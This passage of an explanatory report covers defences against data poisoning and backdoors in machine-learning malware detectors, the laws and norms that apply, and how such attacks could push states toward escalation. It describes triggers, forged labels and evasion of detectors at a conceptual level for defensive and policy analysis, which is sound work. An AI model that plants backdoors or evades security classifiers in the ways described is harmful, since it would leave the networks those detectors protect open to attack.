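Voting does not help if an attacker has altered the training code, since the same code trains every model. The vendor has to protect the code, the packages and the computers separately.

A digital signature on a model lets the customer check that the file is the one the publisher released. This stops an attacker who replaces the file on a download site, but not one who changed the model before the publisher signed it. Lohn describes how attackers changed the code of Juniper Networks, a maker of network equipment, and customers around the world installed the altered code for several years. One change added a secret password that looked like the debugging code programmers often leave behind. A valid signature would have shown only that the software came from Juniper.

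An inventory lists every dataset, pre-trained model, package and compiler that went into a release. When someone discovers a malicious package, the vendor can use the inventory to quickly see which of its models may be affected, though this does not prevent an attack. Lohn recommended that US defence and intelligence agencies list the most critical shared resources, and that a trusted source offer copies checked for security. Such a repository would protect many developers but also be a valuable target.

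The NSA and its partners advise customers to ask for a formal certificate that a supplier's data contains no known compromised material. The word "known" makes this a weak assurance, because a supplier that failed to detect poisoned data could still sign the certificate honestly.

Developers can also pin their packages, recording the exact version and fingerprint of each one and refusing anything else. A developer who had pinned an earlier version of Microsoft's agent-framework would not have automatically installed the two malicious versions. But pinning delays security fixes, so someone has to review and approve updates regularly.

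In an isolated build, the vendor uses a computer with no internet connection and sets it up from a clean copy each time. Malware like that used against SolarWinds, which waited on the build system, would have to get in again for every release. If the vendor can make training repeatable, it can also train the model on two separate systems and compare the results. Levine and Feizi made training repeatable by fixing the order of the data and the starting point for random choices. A mismatch would be a reason to investigate, although the comparison could miss a backdoor in code that both systems share.

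Access controls limit who can change the data, code and weights. The vendor can require a second person to approve each change, but that person needs separate login credentials. Otherwise an intruder can approve their own changes, as happened with LiteLLM.

### Several detectors and a way back

A vendor can deploy several detectors so that one catches what another misses. Hoffman warns that differently trained models may still learn the same false patterns. In the Bi-Iocane experiment, the same forged labels worked against all eight detectors, although their designs were very different. Detectors therefore need different sources of data and labels, as well as different designs, to provide independent protection against poisoning.

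Tools that do not learn are useful because they have no training to poison. A signature can still catch malware that a backdoored classifier passes, if an analyst has seen that malware before. A sandbox may catch new malware from its behaviour. Hoffman adds that in many laboratory attacks on classifiers, the altered malware no longer works. A state with time to test its malware could avoid such failures.

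In a staged release, a vendor gives a new model to a small share of customers first. Suppose the vendor protects ten million computers and starts with 1 per cent of them. If a forged label makes the model block a program found on one computer in 1,000, the mistake will affect about 100 computers instead of 10,000, and the vendor can withdraw the model before it reaches the rest. A staged release would not reveal a backdoor, because an attacker has no reason to use it during the trial.

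Running the previous model alongside the new one could expose a backdoor when the attacker first uses it. If only the new model was poisoned, the old one should still flag the malware that the new one passes. But the vendor would have to find that file among harmless disagreements. If customers encounter one million new files a day and 0.1 per cent of them produce this kind of disagreement, the vendor has 1,000 files to examine, which would take 167 hours a day at ten minutes each. The vendor would need to check most of them automatically in a sandbox and leave the rest to human reviewers.

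A vendor that discovers poisoning may not be able to fix the model quickly. A repair may require expensive retraining and may make the model worse at its normal work, according to *Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (Musser, Spring and colleagues, 2023), a report on a workshop of security and legal experts. Musser, Spring and colleagues expect organisations to keep using some flawed models and add other protections around them.

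Rolling back to an earlier model is faster than training a replacement, if the vendor has kept one from before the poisoning. The earlier model will miss more recent malware, so this is a temporary solution. The vendor may also not know how far back to go. Intruders can remain hidden for more than a year, so a vendor that retrains every six months might have to go back at least two versions. Good records of where the data came from would let the vendor remove the poisoned files and train a replacement.

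### Robustness and accuracy on new malware

In his December 2021 paper, Hoffman argues that making a model harder to deceive often makes it less accurate. Stopping a model from using false shortcuts that an attacker could exploit also deprives it of information that was often useful. He gives the example of a model that detects malware communicating with its operators. Training it on disguised traffic can make it better at recognising the disguise but worse at detecting ordinary malicious traffic.

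The right balance depends on the customer. Suppose, for example, that attackers have altered 1 per cent of 10,000 malicious files to deceive a classifier.

| | Ordinary malware missed | Altered malware missed | Total missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate model (catches 99% of ordinary, 10% of altered) | 99 | 90 | 189 |
| Robust model (catches 97% of ordinary, 80% of altered) | 297 | 20 | 317 |

The accurate model misses fewer files when less than about 2.8 per cent of the malware is altered. A company that protects millions of home computers might reasonably choose it. A defence ministry might prefer the robust model, because a single altered file from a foreign intelligence service could do more harm than 200 pieces of common malware. If both buy the same product, the vendor's choice of model may suit only one of them.

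One way to accept this trade-off deliberately is a monotonic classifier, which learns only signs that a file is malicious. Adding something to a file can raise its score but never lower it. Skylight's trick of appending strings from a game would therefore not have worked. The same property should block a backdoor whose trigger only adds to the features. If the model G catches a malicious file x, so that G(x) = 1, then

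G(T(x)) ≥ G(x) = 1,

and the file with the trigger cannot come out as benign. This requires features that grow or stay the same when someone adds content, which is not true of the share of each byte value in a file. An attacker could also poison the model to ignore a sign of malware altogether, without using a trigger. Hoffman says that monotonic classifiers are less accurate overall, but that defenders know better which attacks they resist. Microsoft's antivirus service used three of them alongside other models.

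Hoffman's evidence mostly concerns evasion, and he acknowledges that studies of cyber defence make up a tiny part of research on robustness. He also mentions newer training methods that reduce accuracy less, so the trade-off is not fixed. But several protections against poisoning involve a similar trade-off. Deep Partition Aggregation gives each model less data, and delayed relabelling makes the data older. If a vendor waits 90 days for its labels, even a newly trained model's training data will include no malware that first appeared in the past three months.

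A vendor could reduce this drawback by using two models. One would learn quickly from recent files, and the other only from older files with settled labels. If the recent model passed a file that the older one flagged, the vendor could send the file for further checks. Poison that had remained in the data for more than 90 days would still reach both models.

### What guidance and law require

NIST's 2025 taxonomy and the 2025 joint guidance from the NSA and its partners are both voluntary. In announcing the guidance, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) only "encouraged" organisations to review it (*New Best Practices Guide for Securing AI Data Released*, 2025). The guidance concentrates on practical steps for handling data, while the taxonomy gives developers common names for attacks and describes known countermeasures and their limits.

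Article 15 of the European Union's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have appropriate measures against attacks on their training data and pre-trained components. These duties are law but do not yet apply. Most malware detectors probably fall outside Article 15. The most obvious reason to class a detector as high-risk would be that it is a safety component of critical infrastructure, but the Act's introduction excludes components used only for cybersecurity from that category. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes.

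The US Congress addressed the problem more directly in its annual defence law, enacted in December 2025. *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1512* (2025) gave the Secretary of Defense 180 days to adopt a department-wide policy on AI security. The policy must cover tampering with models, supply-chain attacks and malicious code in model files. The law also required the department to report to Congress by 31 August 2026 on gaps in its security, including the risks of models from foreign countries of concern.

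*FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025) requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework that covers data poisoning, tampering and insider threats, and to use procurement rules to make contractors follow it. The section defines AI technology to include training data, source code and model weights, so the rules could cover most of the training pipeline. But the Secretary must weigh security against how much it would slow development, and must give priority to the most capable AI systems. A small malware classifier might therefore receive less attention than a large language model, even if the classifier protects an important network.

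Section 1513 binds the Secretary now, but it will bind contractors only once the department has changed its procurement rules. The law firm Crowell & Moring's *CMMC for AI?* points out that Congress set no deadline for the framework or the rules, and required only a progress update by 16 June 2026. Congress wants the department to build on the Cybersecurity Maturity Model Certification, a scheme for checking contractors' security that took years to finalise.

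On 13 July 2026, the department's chief information officer suspended the move to that scheme's second phase, according to a procurement memo from the Department of War (2026), as the Department of Defense now calls itself. Contracts can still require companies to assess their own security, and the department still requires baseline compliance with a general NIST standard for protecting sensitive information. That standard can make a break-in harder, but it was not written to detect poisoned files that arrive through a public repository.

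Another part of the law, *FY2026 NDAA, Section 6601* (2025), requires the NSA's director to produce guidance on protecting AI from theft or sabotage by other states, but the section's summary does not mention any duty for companies to follow it. Section 1513 would also not cover a security company without Pentagon contracts, even if hospitals, banks and power companies relied on its classifier.

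## Would attacks on training make conflict between states more likely, and what rules apply?

A government can also protect its defences by breaking into a likely attacker's networks to find out what it is preparing. Hoffman thinks machine-learning defences would make this more tempting, because defenders who can't harden a model against every attack will spy on the attacker's tools instead. He also expects attackers to try to reach the model's training early, since they can't count on evading the model later. He considers this dangerous because each side then discovers the other's intruders and takes them for the start of an attack.

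### Why a defender would spy on an attacker

A developer who retrains a model to resist one kind of deception may leave it open to another. Hoffman cites work by Tramèr and colleagues, who defeated 13 published defences. He also cites research in which models that learned by playing against an opponent tended to adapt to that opponent and remain vulnerable to unfamiliar attacks.

If no model can resist every attack, the defender has to choose which ones to prepare for. Suppose there are 200 plausible methods of attack and the defender has time to train against ten. Ten methods chosen at random have a 5 per cent chance of including the one the adversary will use. If spies can narrow the list to 20, the chance rises to 50 per cent.

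Stolen information can also help a defender without retraining. A defender who gets a copy of the attacker's malware can write a signature for it and send that to many products at once. US Cyber Command already publishes information about adversaries' malware so that companies can block it. A state might also watch attacks on other countries' defences, since an attack that works on one model often works on another.

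Governments do spy for defensive reasons. Lohn says national governments have special roles in cyber defence, including penetrating rival networks and warning others of what an adversary can do. There is less evidence that machine learning gives them a stronger motive to spy. The research on broken defences mostly concerns evasion, and Hoffman himself says it is too early for firm conclusions. The motive could be stronger for backdoors, because scanners are unreliable and the attacker's own files may be the best place to learn the trigger.

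### The security dilemma

A security dilemma arises when one state's efforts to protect itself make another state feel less safe. The second state responds with measures of its own, and both may end up less secure. In 1978 the political scientist Robert Jervis argued that the danger is greatest when attacking is easier than defending and when states cannot tell offensive preparations from defensive ones.

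In a 2025 study, Lohn collected nine arguments that cyberspace favours attackers, nine that it favours defenders, and 48 propositions about the character of cyber conflict, and considered how AI might change each one. He concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI will help attackers or defenders more, and called his assessments preliminary.

Hoffman's argument could hold even if AI favoured defenders overall, because it depends more on whether states can tell attack from defence. An intruder who can copy files from a training system may also be able to change them. Even a state that copied a rival's detector only to improve its own would weaken the rival's defence, because it could use the copy to work out how to evade the detector.

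There appears to be no public case of a government finding a foreign intruder in the training environment of a cyber defence, so how a government would react is conjecture.

### Two paths to escalation

Hoffman borrows two paths to escalation described by Jervis and Jason Healey, a scholar of cyber conflict. In one, cyber operations steadily intensify in peacetime. Healey and Jervis argue that these operations have grown in scope and scale over three decades. Some calm a dispute, while others provoke the target into operations of its own.

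A simple model shows why small changes could matter. Suppose that each intrusion provokes r new ones on average. A single intrusion then leads to a total of

1 + r + r² + … = 1/(1 − r)

intrusions, as long as r is below 1. The total is 2 if r is 0.5 and 10 if r is 0.9. If r reaches 1, the exchange never dies out. Hoffman's argument implies that machine learning would raise r, because knowledge of the opponent becomes more valuable, states have to act earlier, and any contact with a defence can look like preparation to defeat it. Nobody has measured r, so the size of the effect is unknown.

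Attacks on training could also make conflict more likely by adding pressure in a crisis. Healey and Jervis note a widespread belief that cyberattacks work best with surprise. If war seems close, each side may therefore want to strike the other's command and communications systems before it loses the chance. Hoffman adds that an attack designed for one version of a model may stop working when the model changes. A defender who hurries to retrain could therefore push the attacker into acting at once.

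*Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026), a study for Israel's Institute for National Security Studies, describes dormant poisoning as a way to prepare for a conflict long before it starts. The trigger could be something that appears only in wartime, such as a certain pattern of radio interference. Hershkovitz sees a "deterrence deficit", because defenders can't threaten to punish an attack they haven't detected. The attacker can't easily use a hidden backdoor as a threat either, because revealing it would let the defender remove it.

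His account of the strategic effects is largely conceptual. None of his four main cases is a backdoor in a cyber defence, and two of them come from research.

### An old intrusion discovered during a crisis

In a hypothetical standoff between two states, the defender's security team discovers that hackers from the rival state entered the training environment of a military malware detector 14 months ago. The logs cover only the past six months, so the team cannot tell whether the hackers looked around and left, copied the model, or planted a backdoor.

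The team puts the chance of a backdoor at 10 per cent and runs a scanner that catches half of all backdoored models and wrongly flags a tenth of clean ones. If the scanner flags the detector, the chance of a backdoor rises to

(0.1 × 0.5) / (0.1 × 0.5 + 0.9 × 0.1) ≈ 36 per cent.

If the scanner finds nothing, the chance falls only to about 6 per cent. Neither result is conclusive, and the scan can't show whether the hackers copied the model to practise evading it.

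Some of the state's leaders now propose striking first. Suppose the state would lose 100 units if the rival attacked successfully. A pre-emptive strike would prevent the attack, but the state would lose 20 units, including losses from the rival's retaliation. The expected loss from waiting is the chance of an attack, times the chance that the defence fails, times the 100 units.

| What the leaders believe | Chance of an attack | Chance that the defence fails | Damage | Expected loss from waiting |
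|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the discovery | 30% | 10% | 100 | 3 |
| The rival may have copied or sabotaged the detector | 30% | 60% | 100 | 18 |
| The intrusion also means that an attack is coming | 50% | 60% | 100 | 30 |
| The same, but backup systems halve the damage | 50% | 60% | 50 | 15 |

In this example, striking looks better than waiting only if the leaders both doubt the detector and take the intrusion as a sign of the rival's intentions. That is a weak inference, because the hackers broke in long before the crisis and states spy on one another all the time. Hoffman warns that leaders under pressure could make this mistake.

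A strike would probably be less useful than the table makes it look, because it would not remove a backdoor from the detector and might not stop the attack. The leaders could instead disconnect the most important systems, return to an older model or put more analysts on watch.

Leaders could also react too cautiously. Hershkovitz expects that suspicion of poisoning alone could lead them to slow their decisions or abandon AI tools. A rival could exploit this by leaving signs of a break-in so that the defender switches off a working detector.

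### Reasons to expect restraint

Hoffman acknowledges that cyber operations have rarely provoked forceful responses. One proposition Lohn examined is that cyber conflict has escalated within cyberspace but not yet beyond it. The US response to the compromise of SolarWinds, a widely used supplier, supports this. In 2021 the United States imposed sanctions and expelled ten Russian diplomats. But the two countries were not on the brink of war, so the case is better evidence about peacetime than about a crisis.

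Leaders may also tolerate spying because they do it themselves. After his May 2026 summit with Chinese President Xi Jinping, US President Donald Trump told reporters that Xi had raised American cyberattacks on China. Trump added, "what they do, we do too", according to CSIS's *What the Trump-Xi Summit Revealed, and Left Unsaid, About U.S.-China Tech Competition*. It is less certain that either government would tolerate sabotage of its military defences.

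Some scholars think that cyber operations can even calm a crisis, because they let a leader respond to a provocation without using military force. The time needed to prepare a cyberattack may also help. Hoffman cites Erica Borghard and Shawn Lonergan, who argue that a state can't produce a cyberattack on demand for immediate retaliation. The same is true of backdoors, but a state that planted one years ago wouldn't face that delay.

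Better security would change the incentives. Security expert Bruce Schneier compared machine-learning security to cryptography in the 1990s, when researchers regularly broke new methods. Cryptography later became one of the strongest parts of computer security. Nicholas Carlini, a leading researcher on attacks against models, was more pessimistic in 2019 and compared machine-learning security to cryptography in the 1920s.

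Robust models would reduce defenders' need to spy on attackers' tools but give attackers more reason to sabotage training. Fragile models would have the opposite effects, so Hoffman expects some of the danger to remain in either case. Good training records might reduce it on both sides. They would make sabotage harder to hide, and the defender in the invented crisis could have used them to check whether anyone had altered the detector.

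### Damage to bystanders

A backdoor in a shared component could draw uninvolved states into the dispute. Hershkovitz notes that defence and intelligence agencies often fine-tune public models, and that operators of critical infrastructure reuse open-source ones.

Suppose 2,000 organisations, including five that the attacker is targeting, build detectors on the same backdoored model, and the backdoor survives in 40 per cent of the detectors. About 800 organisations would have a backdoored detector, but only about two of those organisations would be targets. If several governments found the backdoor, each might reasonably conclude that it was the intended victim.

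Hoffman also gives the example of a state that sabotages the systems protecting a rival's critical infrastructure, after which a third party exploits the opening and sets off a crisis. The rival might blame the first state for an attack that state neither ordered nor wanted. A backdoor trigger that works only with the first state's own malware would reduce this risk.

Mass poisoning of a public malware repository would be even less selective, since it could harm every defender who trains on it. Hoffman therefore expects such poisoning mainly from attackers who care little about collateral damage.

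### What international rules cover

The closest international rule is a voluntary norm on supply chains. In 2015 a UN group of government experts from 20 countries, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed that states should take reasonable steps to protect the integrity of the supply chain. The group also agreed that states should seek to prevent the use of "harmful hidden functions" in digital products. In 2021 a working group open to all UN members and a new expert group both reaffirmed the 2015 norms.

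A backdoor in a commercial malware detector fits the phrase "harmful hidden functions" well. Poisoned files in a public repository are a less obvious case, because the norm does not mention training data and the files may be harmless in themselves. The norm is not legally binding. Russia and the United States had both accepted it before the SolarWinds operation, which the United States attributes to Russia, though Russia denies responsibility.

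Another of the 2015 norms is that states should not harm the systems of each other's authorised computer emergency response teams. This could cover a detector that such a team uses, but not most detectors in companies and ministries.

Binding international law also applies in cyberspace, but governments disagree about what it prohibits. It does not generally ban espionage, so copying a model may be lawful even if it leaves the owner exposed to attack. An operation usually counts as prohibited intervention only if it coerces a state in matters that state has the right to decide for itself. A secret, unused backdoor doesn't obviously coerce anyone. It is also unlikely to count as a use of force, because governments usually judge that by an operation's scale and effects.

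A breach of sovereignty might be easier to establish. France said in 2019 that a state breaches French sovereignty if it carries out a cyberattack on French systems or causes effects on French territory by digital means. Britain said in 2018 that it saw no separate rule on sovereignty in cyberspace beyond the ban on intervention. France would therefore probably consider a break-in that altered a French training system unlawful, but Britain might not if the break-in involved no coercion. If the attacker only uploaded harmless files to a foreign repository, even France might have trouble showing a breach before the backdoor had any effect.

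In an armed conflict, states may attack only military objectives and must take care to spare civilians and civilian objects. Lawyers disagree about whether data counts as an "object". The *Tallinn Manual 2.0*, a 2017 study of international law in cyberspace, reports that most of its experts thought it does not. Israel also holds that only tangible things are objects, while France considers some civilian data protected.

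The dispute matters for sabotaged models because their weights and training sets are data. Some lawyers would treat an operation as an attack if it stopped a system from working, even without physical damage. A backdoored detector is a hard case because it works except on the attacker's chosen files. If those files then shut down a hospital, lawyers could judge the operation by that harm, but they would still disagree about whether planting the backdoor was itself an attack.

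### Mutual restraint and verification

Hoffman recommends that states discuss mutual restraint on the most destabilising attacks on machine learning and explain their intentions to one another. He does not propose specific terms, but states could, for example, promise not to poison public malware repositories, not to put backdoors in widely shared models, or not to tamper with the defences of nuclear command systems.

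Such promises would be very hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but a backdoor may look like any other part of a model. To search for one, inspectors would need access to the model and perhaps its training data, and their government would also learn from that access how to evade the model. Checking a rival's detector for sabotage also wouldn't show whether the rival had sabotaged anyone else's.

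A state might therefore learn of a violation only after an attack, and would still have to prove who was responsible. If a violator expected only a 3 per cent chance of exposure, as in the earlier invented example, fear of discovery would do little to deter it.

A promise not to poison shared components might last longer because it relies less on trust. Two rivals that use the same software packages and malware repositories would both suffer if either poisoned them. That incentive to keep the promise disappears if each country builds its own models from its own sources.

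### The US–China dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' announcements, and neither quoted passage mentions poisoned training data, backdoors or supply chains. Berkowitz (2026) pointed out in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is also unclear which incidents would be serious enough to report.

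On 10 November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Such an exchange could help both countries find backdoors, but detailed knowledge of a rival's tests would also help an attacker design a backdoor that passes them.

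Later that month, Trump and Xi agreed in Shenzhen that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, Bessent said in an interview reported in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). No written statement after the talks included the understanding, according to VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* adds that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

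Human control could stop a compromised system from launching a counterattack by itself. It does less against a backdoored detector, which raises no alarm for a person to review.

The incident channel could be more useful in a crisis like the invented one. The defender could tell its rival that it had found the intrusion and ask for an explanation. The rival would be unlikely to admit to spying, and the defender would have little reason to believe a denial. But the defender could explain that its emergency retraining was a precaution, so the rival would be less likely to mistake it for preparation for war. Either side could also use the channel to warn the other about a backdoor in a package that both countries use, without having to confess to anything.

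The two countries' armed forces have a separate forum for such problems, a working group on crisis communications and prevention. It met in Washington on 2 and 3 November, according to The Korea Times' *US is not pursuing 'strangulation of China', top Pentagon official says* (2026), which does not mention attacks on AI training.
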